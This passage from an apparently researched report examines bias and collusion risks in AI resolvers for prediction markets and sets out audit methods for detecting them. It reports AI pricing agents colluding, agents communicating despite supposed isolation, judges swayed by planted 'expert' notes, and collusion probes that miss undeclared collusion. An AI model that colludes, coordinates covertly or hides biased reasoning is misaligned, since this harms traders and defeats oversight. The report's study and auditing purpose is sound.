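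The remaining 10.4% still deserves attention because larger models had more of it. On the general knowledge test, this remainder rose from 3 points for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model tested to 19 for the largest. Roytburg and colleagues got consistent results when they used only cases where the other model had given the same wrong answer, so a shared mistake doesn't fully explain the remainder. Their models were mostly older than those of Pombal and colleagues, who didn't use this control. GPT-5's ratio of 20 might be considerably smaller with it.

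More recent models showed no clear favouritism when they didn't know whose work they were judging. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rate their own and one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten gave their own choices a higher average score than they gave the others', but other judges tended to like the same choices. Two judges barely distinguished between choices, with at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. After the researchers dropped those two and adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, the models' average preference for their own choices was 0.003 points. Because the models wrote no prose, the experiment can't rule out a preference for a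 familiar writing style.

### Models trained on the judge's output

A judge can also favour a model that learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a small model on answers written by GPT-4o and another on answers written by Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Gemini then compared the two students' answers. The leakage score, which measures how much the judges favoured their own students, was 23.6%. A score of 24% would mean, for example, that each judge preferred its own student 62% of the time and the other judge preferred that student 38% of the time. The score fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that had written the training answers.

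| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect didn't appear in every pairing, and the score was close to zero when Llama 3.3 replaced Gemini. The judges did little better than chance at recognising their students' work, so they didn't need to know who wrote an answer to favour it. A small classifier could tell three students apart 82% of the time, which suggests the students had picked up recognisable habits of style or format.

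A rule that barred traders from using the resolver's model family would miss an agent from another company that was trained on the resolver's output, and developers often don't disclose their training data. Even a rule that covered such agents would be hard to apply to a market, because a market needs one ruling for all its traders. *CoEval* (2026) describes a way to rank models in which no judge scores a model from its own developer, but a ranking can use different judges for different models.

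### From grading essays to ruling on facts

In most of these experiments, the judge reads something that one of the models wrote. A resolver normally reads the contract's rules and some news articles, not the forecaster's reasoning. It has no style to recognise, because one model's "yes" looks the same as another's. The question also usually has a right answer that other people can check. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems. Pombal and colleagues found that models judging medical advice showed stronger self-preference when they assessed communication than when they assessed whether a response had followed instructions.

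Style could still matter in a dispute. In the design by Hossain and colleagues, a trader who challenges a decision writes a counter-argument for the resolver model to evaluate. The trader could use the same model to write it, and the resolver might be more likely to accept it than an equally good argument in another style.

A platform could have an unrelated model rewrite both sides' arguments first. When Li and colleagues used a third model to remove stylistic habits from the students' answers, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. But paraphrasing did not reduce bias in their separate test against human ratings. Reducing each argument to a list of factual claims with sources would probably be safer, since that leaves less of the original wording.

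### When a model knows which answer is its own

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges, sometimes falsely, who had chosen the story elements. The same choices scored about 0.43 points higher when labelled "your own selection" than when attributed to "another language model". Whether the label was true made no significant difference. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but slightly lowered feasibility scores. A resolver could therefore favour a forecast merely because its instructions label that forecast as the resolver's own.

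Models also stick to their earlier answers when they can see them. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice supposedly from another model, and then asked for a final answer. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid its first choice, but only 13.1% of the time when they showed it. When the advice contradicted the first choice, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time with that choice hidden and 39% with it shown.

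Gemma was much less likely to keep an answer that was obviously wrong. In an easier task, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It switched back 74.5% of the time. A resolver that behaved similarly would usually abandon a forecast that the evidence plainly contradicted, but might keep one when the contract was ambiguous. Gemma 3 12B is a small model and well behind current ones, although GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept answers they could see.

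A resolver might also defer to someone else's stated view. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could run code and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. Adding a false note that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the agent anyway. When the note misled the two Claude judges, they had usually found the right answer before deferring to the expert.

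The operator of a resolver could exploit this without mentioning a bet, by adding a note to the prompt that its analysts had confirmed a "yes". Publishing the full prompt before trading would expose the note. But the judge might also find a similar claim while gathering evidence. In the experiment, a note partway through the record of the agent's work had about half the effect of one in the judge's instructions.

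### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model's own forecast or bet changes how it resolves a question. Bosse and colleagues had Gemini resolve questions that it also forecast, but they didn't test whether knowing its forecasts would have changed its rulings. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models bet fictional coins on whether other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. Their largest bets were right about 99% of the time and their smallest about 74%, so the models bet more when they were more likely to be right, even though the coins were fictional. But code had determined the correct answers, so no model could settle its own bet.

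A direct test could use a few hundred past contracts, some clear and some disputed. The model would first forecast each one from articles published before the event. Fresh copies of the same model would then resolve each contract several times from a fixed set of later articles. What the copies are told about the earlier forecast or a trading position would vary between runs.

| What the resolver sees besides the rules and articles | What it helps to test |
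|---|---|
| Nothing else | How the model rules when it has no side |
| Its real forecast, labelled as its own | Whether it sticks to its forecast |
| Its forecast reversed, so that 90% becomes 10%, labelled as its own | Whether it sticks to a forecast that the evidence may contradict |
| The reversed forecast, labelled as another model's | Whether it would follow anyone's forecast |
| A position of 1,000 "yes" contracts | Whether money pulls it towards "yes" |
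| A position of 1,000 "no" contracts | Whether money pulls it towards "no" |

Reversing the forecast matters because good forecasts are usually right, so a model that forecasts 90% and later rules "yes" may just be following the evidence. If the researchers tell it that it forecast 10%, favouring that forecast would mean ruling "no", while the evidence will often support "yes".

For the same reason, every contract should be tested with the model holding each position. Suppose the model rules "yes" on 56% of contracts when it holds "yes" and on 44% of the same contracts when it holds "no". With enough runs to average out random variation, only the position could explain the 12-point gap.

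The instructions should ask for an accurate ruling and set no profit goal, since a model told to maximise profit might favour its own forecasts only because it was following instructions. A second version of the test could let the resolver search for its own evidence, because bias might affect which sources it looks for and when it stops looking.

### What trading agents do together

Most experiments on coordination between models ask them to set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. The agents couldn't send messages, but they could see past prices and keep notes. Small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on prices, and the results extended to auctions.

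Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested which differences between agents break up collusion. Two matched agents that valued long-term profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one agent valued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to data on its rival's past prices. It barely changed, at 21%, when a larger model was paired with a smaller one. With five agents, the markup was only 3%.

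Copies of one model don't necessarily collude more than different models do. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets with four sellers, using inexpensive versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, all-Claude markets reached 79%, all-Gemini markets 72% and all-DeepSeek markets 24%. All-GPT markets gained nothing because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away.

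Overall, markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets, although those with one seller from each developer were. Lee also describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of the same model colluded no more strongly than mixed pairs. A ban on shared model families therefore looks like a weak defence against collusion, though it might reduce shared errors.

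*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes another experiment, in which agents acted as three buyers and three sellers in auctions with eight rounds and an optional private chat. Their instructions were to maximise profit and didn't suggest any use for the chat. Sellers used it to propose minimum prices and take turns winning. OpenAI's o3 then scored the games for illegal conduct out of 10. It gave at least 7 to 75% of Grok 4's games and 19% of Grok 3 Beta's.

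Those percentages are less reliable than the messages, because o3 also scored its own games. When the sellers couldn't message one another, some arranged exact prices with buyers instead. The scoring counted this as collusion too, but a buyer and a seller who agree on a price may only be bargaining.

### Whether a trader and a resolver would collude

Pricing agents have reasons to cooperate that a resolver may lack. They profit from high prices, see what their rivals do, and can punish a price cut in the next round. If a fresh copy of a model rules on one contract and then shuts down, a trader can't reward or punish it for its ruling.

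The pricing results apply more directly to a token vote in which bots both trade and vote, as UMA allows. Those bots can profit from rulings, meet again in later disputes and see how others voted once the votes are public. One bot could vote for the outcome another has bet on and expect the same help in a later dispute, much as the sellers in the auctions took turns.

If a trader and a resolver both work to increase one operator's profit, the resolver has a reason to rule in favour of the trader's bet without being offered anything in return. It only has to learn about the bet, which it could do through a message, a shared file or notes left from an earlier session. Platforms can't assume that the two are isolated from each other. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another.

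Two copies of a model could in principle coordinate without contact by following a convention, such as resolving every unclear contract as "yes". The trading copy would then buy "yes" whenever a contract's wording was vague. But a resolver with no interest in the trader's profits has no reason to adopt this convention, and other traders could notice the pattern in past rulings and make the same trade.

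### The sceptical view

A sceptic would say that a resolver with no memory, no money at stake and no knowledge of anyone's position has nothing to favour. The blind test by Chae and colleagues supports this, as does the finding that Gemma changed its answer more often when it couldn't see its first choice. If the sceptic is right, a platform gains more by controlling what the resolver can see than by finding out which model each trader uses. The argument doesn't cover errors that the resolver and traders share, which can occur without favouritism.

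The platform would also have to keep the resolver from finding this information while it works. A resolver that searches the web might find a leaderboard that lists its own forecast by name, or a trading firm's post about the bets its agents have made. Giving the resolver a set of articles chosen in advance, instead of letting it search, would prevent this, provided that whoever chooses them holds no position and leaves out such pages.

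## How biased or collusive resolution could be detected

A resolver is biased if, given the same facts and evidence, its rulings change with the bets that it or its operator holds. This definition turns Gensyn's condition for credible neutrality into a test in which an auditor keeps the contract and the articles fixed, varies the bets, and checks whether the rulings change.

Profit alone doesn't show bias. In the earlier example, a trader who shared most of the judge's errors collected on 915 of the 1,000 contracts, although the judge knew nothing about any bet. DL News used blockchain records to identify a trader who was among the ten biggest winners in seven recently disputed Polymarket markets. The trader denied any wrongdoing, and someone who was good at reading contracts could have the same record. Losses don't rule out bias either, since a resolver could favour its operator in one large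 market and rule honestly in all the others.

### Rerunning a case with the bets reversed

The strongest method is to rerun cases the resolver has already settled, using the direct test proposed earlier, which reverses bets and relabels forecasts. The auditor restores the exact prompt and articles, then changes only what the resolver could see about bets or forecasts, such as a shared file listing the operator's contracts.

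A changed ruling is weak evidence of bias if the model often rules differently on the same input, as GPT-4o did when Wen and colleagues reran it. Reproducible execution removes this variation, and averaging over many runs reduces it. Trivial edits can also change rulings. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of two answers. An auditor should therefore also test a neutral edit, such as a bet on an unrelated market, and count only the changes beyond those the neutral edit causes.

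Comparing each contract with itself makes this test efficient. Let *a* be the share of contracts on which the ruling follows the bet both times, and *b* the share on which it goes against the bet both times. The number of contracts needed is about

(1.96 × √(*a* + *b*) + 0.84 × √(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²))² / (*a* − *b*)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an unbiased resolver would fail the test 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of catching a resolver with a bias of this size, at 80%. If *a* is 4% and *b* is 1%, the auditor needs about 430 contracts. Kota quotes half a cent per ruling for UMA's bot, and at that price running each contract twice would cost less than $5.

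Reading a resolver's explanations is not a reliable way to detect bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose between pairs of answers labelled as dating from 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, yet none of its written reasons mentioned the date. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the date in roughly half of their reasons, and their choices still shifted by more than 30 points. These models are old by now, but an explanation that leaves out the operator's bet would be weak evidence that the bet had no effect.

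Reruns can also provide evidence that a judge is unbiased. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changed who was said to have written scientific manuscripts. One model's average score was 7.43 with the authors hidden, 7.44 with prestigious authors and 7.38 with less prestigious ones. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) came closer to testing a financial interest. It varied details of court cases, including whether the presiding judge had no savings or a million yuan.

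A rerun can miss bias that enters before the ruling or outside the prompt. If the resolver searched harder for evidence that suited its bet, a rerun on the saved articles would not reveal this. The auditor would have to repeat the search, on a web that has since changed. If the operator told the resolver its position through an unlogged channel, the auditor would have no recorded position to reverse. Editing the prompt also would not reveal a habit trained into the model's weights, such as resolving every vague contract as "yes".

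### Comparing the resolver with a blind panel

An auditor can detect a resolver's bias toward its operator's bets by giving the same contracts and evidence, with no information about trades, to a panel of models from other families. The auditor then checks whether the resolver sides with those bets more often than the panel does.

The comparison has to be with the panel's rulings on the same contracts. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Models from four open families judged answers written by other models from those families. When the researchers compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen appeared biased by 16 percentage points and Yi not at all. But this comparison was affected by answer quality, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst. When the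 researchers instead compared the support Qwen's answers got from the Qwen judge with the support they got from the other judges, and did the same for Yi, both families showed a bias of 7.6 points.

A firm that researches its bets should win more than half of its disputes, so the blind panel's rulings are a better baseline than 50%. If a resolver rules for its operator's bets in 62% of disputes and the panel sides with the same bets in 60%, that leaves only two percentage points to explain.

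Even those two points may not be favouritism. If the operator trades with the resolver's own model, both will misread some contracts the same way, so the resolver will side with the operator more often than the panel does, even if the resolver has no information about the bets. Rerunning those cases with the bets reversed separates the two explanations, because the ruling will change only if favouritism caused it. The panel can also share the resolver's mistakes, so it is most useful for choosing which cases to rerun.

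### Planting questions with known answers

An auditor can also slip test questions into the resolver's workload, such as old contracts with the names and dates changed, along with articles that settle them. Because the auditor knows the right answers, this can reveal mistakes that the resolver and the panel share.

The test needs decoys as well as traps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) planted faults to see whether models noticed that documents were out of date, and added matched decoys that should have raised no alarm. The models missed some faults when they were also given an incomplete record. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of those faults again, but their false alarms on the decoys also returned. Without the decoys, the warning would have seemed only to help. For a resolver, a decoy might be a contract about a deal that appears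 to be missing a signature but isn't.

A few wrong answers don't show that a resolver is biased, because honest resolvers make mistakes too. Bosse and colleagues found a 4% error rate in their sample, and at that rate an honest resolver has a 91% chance of making at least one mistake in 60 questions. To test for bias, an auditor can toss a coin to decide which side the resolver appears to hold on each question, then count how many mistakes favour that side. If at least nine out of ten do, chance is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce such a result only about 1% of the time. But collecting ten mistakes at a 4% error rate takes about 250 questions.

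A resolver can defeat this method by recognising the planted questions and resolving them honestly. An operator that cheats by hand, and only when it has a large bet, would also pass, because no real money is bet on planted questions. Allowing real bets on them would mean letting customers bet against a platform that already knew the answers.

Outsiders can help find biases that nobody thought to test for. *BiasScope* (2026) automates the search because handwritten lists cover only some of the possible biases. Gensyn suggests bounties, and a platform could pay for any pair of cases that differ in one irrelevant detail but get opposite rulings. The bounty would have to compete with the profit from trading on the flaw, since someone who finds a flaw worth $300 on a single contract may prefer to keep it secret and exploit it on the next fifty.

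### Looking for a pattern in past disputes

Auditors who can't run the resolver, or whose resolvers are people, have to work from past rulings. They can estimate whether rulings follow the positions of related traders with a regression such as

log-odds of a "yes" ruling = *a* + *b* × position + *c* × panel's verdict

Here *position* is 1 if traders connected to the resolver hold "yes", −1 if they hold "no" and 0 if they hold neither. A positive *b* means that rulings tend to favour those traders after controlling for a blind panel's judgement of the evidence. Adding the market price as a control could hide this bias, because the price will already reflect a biased ruling if traders expect one.

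Much of the data is public. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) collected every trade settled on Polymarket's exchange contracts from November 2022 to late September 2026, and Wen and colleagues identified disputes from a status field in Polymarket's data. The small number of disputes limits detection more than access to data does.

Suppose a panel rejects 10% of rulings in disputes where no voter has a bet, and the auditor wants to know whether it rejects more where one does. To detect a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at 5% significance and 80% power, each group needs about

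7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

cases, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² before rounding. For a rise from 10% to 13%, this gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1131) / 0.0009, or about 1,770.

The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) counted more than 1,150 disputed Polymarket markets so far that year. Chepkova had reported the same figure in mid-May, which implies roughly 3,000 a year. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that only 44% ended in "yes" or "no". In another 54%, voters decided only that the proposal had come too early, which is of little use here. If the same share applies, about 1,300 disputes a year are usable. The table assumes that a voter has a bet in one in five of these, the *Wall Street Journal*'s figure for all disputes. More disputes are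 needed in total because the groups with and without a voter's bet are unequal in size.

| Rulings the panel rejects | Cases per group, if equal | Total, if one in five has a voter with a bet | Time at the 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% rising to 13% | 1,770 | 5,900 | 4.5 years |
| 10% rising to 15% | 680 | 2,350 | 1.8 years |
| 10% rising to 20% | 200 | 720 | 7 months |

A bias that doubled the rate of bad rulings would be detected within a year, but one that added three points could continue for years. Detecting the smallest rise would still take about three years if the *Barron's* rate of 72% were correct. Testing wallets one by one takes even longer. An auditor who tests 20 honest wallets at the 5% level should expect one false alarm. Lowering the level to 0.25% for each wallet prevents most false alarms, but raises the number of cases needed from 1,770 to about 3,370.

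Even a clear result could have an innocent explanation, because voters probably bet more often on large, ambiguous markets, where a panel would reject more rulings anyway. The method fails altogether if traders hide their positions in unconnected wallets.

### Tracing wallets, operators and models

Investigators can try to uncover those hidden connections by tracing accounts and payments. An exchange that checks its customers' identities can compare its account records with a list of the resolver's owners and staff. On a blockchain, investigators can follow payments between wallets, but they may miss some links and make false matches, as happened in the newspapers' work on UMA. They have fewer wallets to trace when voting power is concentrated. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, the 13 largest UMA wallets controlled more than 65% of the votes, so an investigator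 who identified their owners would know who could decide any dispute.

A connection between a resolver and a trader shows motive and opportunity but not that a ruling changed, so tracing is the weakest of these methods on its own. However, tracing provides the list of related traders needed for a regression, and a regulator can act on an undisclosed conflict of interest without proving that it affected a ruling.

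The model behind a resolver is much easier to identify than the model behind a trade. Most identification methods examine a model's text or its answers to chosen questions, according to the overview in *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026). *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from one-word answers. A platform could use such a method to check whether a hosted judge is still the model it committed to, but it should treat the result with caution. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026), a test that had worked perfectly in development could be applied to only half of the new cases, and among those it recognised only half of the related pairs.

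Investigators can't question the trader behind an anonymous wallet and can see only what it bought or sold, at what price and when. Choices alone can still help identify a model. In the story-element experiment by Chae and colleagues, a simple classifier identified which of ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. An account with hundreds of trades might be identifiable in a similar way, but all ten models had been given the same task. Traders give their agents different instructions, sources and budgets, and any of these could obscure the differences between models. An identification that is right only about half the time would also be a poor basis for confiscating anyone's winnings.

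### Reading agents' messages and internal activity

If a trader and a resolver are both AI agents on systems an investigator can inspect, their messages may show what they planned. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a private channel during a group task. They scored the messages for signs of collusion and separately measured how much the agents' actions benefited the pair at the group's expense. Some agents planned to collude but then often took harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". A message asking a resolver for a "yes" would therefore be good evidence of an attempt, but the investigator would still have to rerun the case without the message to learn whether it changed the resolution.

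Agents may also collude without leaving any incriminating text. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, can be used without such text, but *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) shows that they mostly detect whether an agent was told to collude. The researchers added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a published probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers. A new probe trained on refusers scored 1.00, but fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the agents' context.

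Another probe, trained on agents that had freely chosen whether to collude, scored 0.73. It caught 45% of collusion attempts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent cases. If those rates held for resolvers and 10 rulings in 1,000 were collusive, the probe would catch four or five of them and wrongly flag about ten honest ones. Using the probe also requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer has if the model is hosted.

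### When nobody agrees on the answer

A resolver has the most room for bias when a contract is ambiguous, like the one on a "permanent" peace with Iran that Dina reported on, and several of these methods work badly on such contracts. A question planted to test how the resolver handles ambiguity cannot have a known answer, and a panel can show only that the resolver reads the contract differently from other models. Liu and colleagues' design takes money from voters who back a wrong outcome, but they accept that such penalties make no sense when a contract has no single right answer.

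An auditor can still detect bias by rerunning the resolver with different operator positions, even without knowing the correct answer. If the resolver reads "permanent" strictly when the operator holds "no" and loosely when the operator holds "yes", the auditor has found bias without having to decide what the word means. This is an advantage of AI resolvers over UMA's voters, who can't forget their bets and vote again.

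The penalty also has to come before voters withdraw their stakes. Liu and colleagues propose paying traders promptly but keeping voters' stakes locked for a period afterwards, so that a reviewer could confiscate them. UMA's voters can withdraw their stakes after a week. An auditor could rerun a suspicious case within that week, but a regression that takes 4.5 years could at best justify changing the rules.

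### What an oracle would have to record

All of these audits depend on records that the oracle makes at the time of the ruling.

| Record | What an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and full prompt, including any memory or shared files | Repeat the ruling with the bets reversed |
| Every search, its results, and a copy of each page as the resolver received it | Check whether the choice of evidence favoured a bet |
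| Every run, including any that the operator discarded | Find out whether someone kept running the judge until it gave a convenient answer |
| The model's list of evidence on each side, and its verdict before any other step | Find rulings that contradict the evidence, or that something else changed |
| Clarifications, messages and manual interventions, with names and times | Identify who could have steered the ruling |
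| Positions of the operator, its staff and affiliates throughout the market | Compare rulings with bets |

Saving links to web pages isn't enough for an audit. Chaos Labs' *Chaos Proofs Oracles* points out that publishers can change a page without notice and that public archives miss some pages. The company has an interest in the problem because it sells a service that proves where data came from, but an auditor still can't repeat a ruling if the articles it relied on have changed.

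The oracle should save the model's own list of evidence, because models' verdicts sometimes contradict it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined cases in which judges gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence, although their instructions allowed them to call it mixed. In most of these cases, the judge had written down the opposing evidence just before giving its verdict. The oracle should also save the verdict separately from the final outcome. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), an audit of a system that screens cryptocurrency transactions, warns that a fixed rule elsewhere in a system can produce the same decision as a biased model. The price check in UMA's bot was such a rule, and an auditor who looked only at outcomes might blame the model for a decision the rule made.

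The oracle could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each file when it rules, which would expose later edits without revealing the contents. It would have to store the trading positions where the resolver can't read them, since seeing them could bias its rulings. It would also have to keep all the files for about five years to detect a bias as small as three percentage points at the 2026 pace of disputes.
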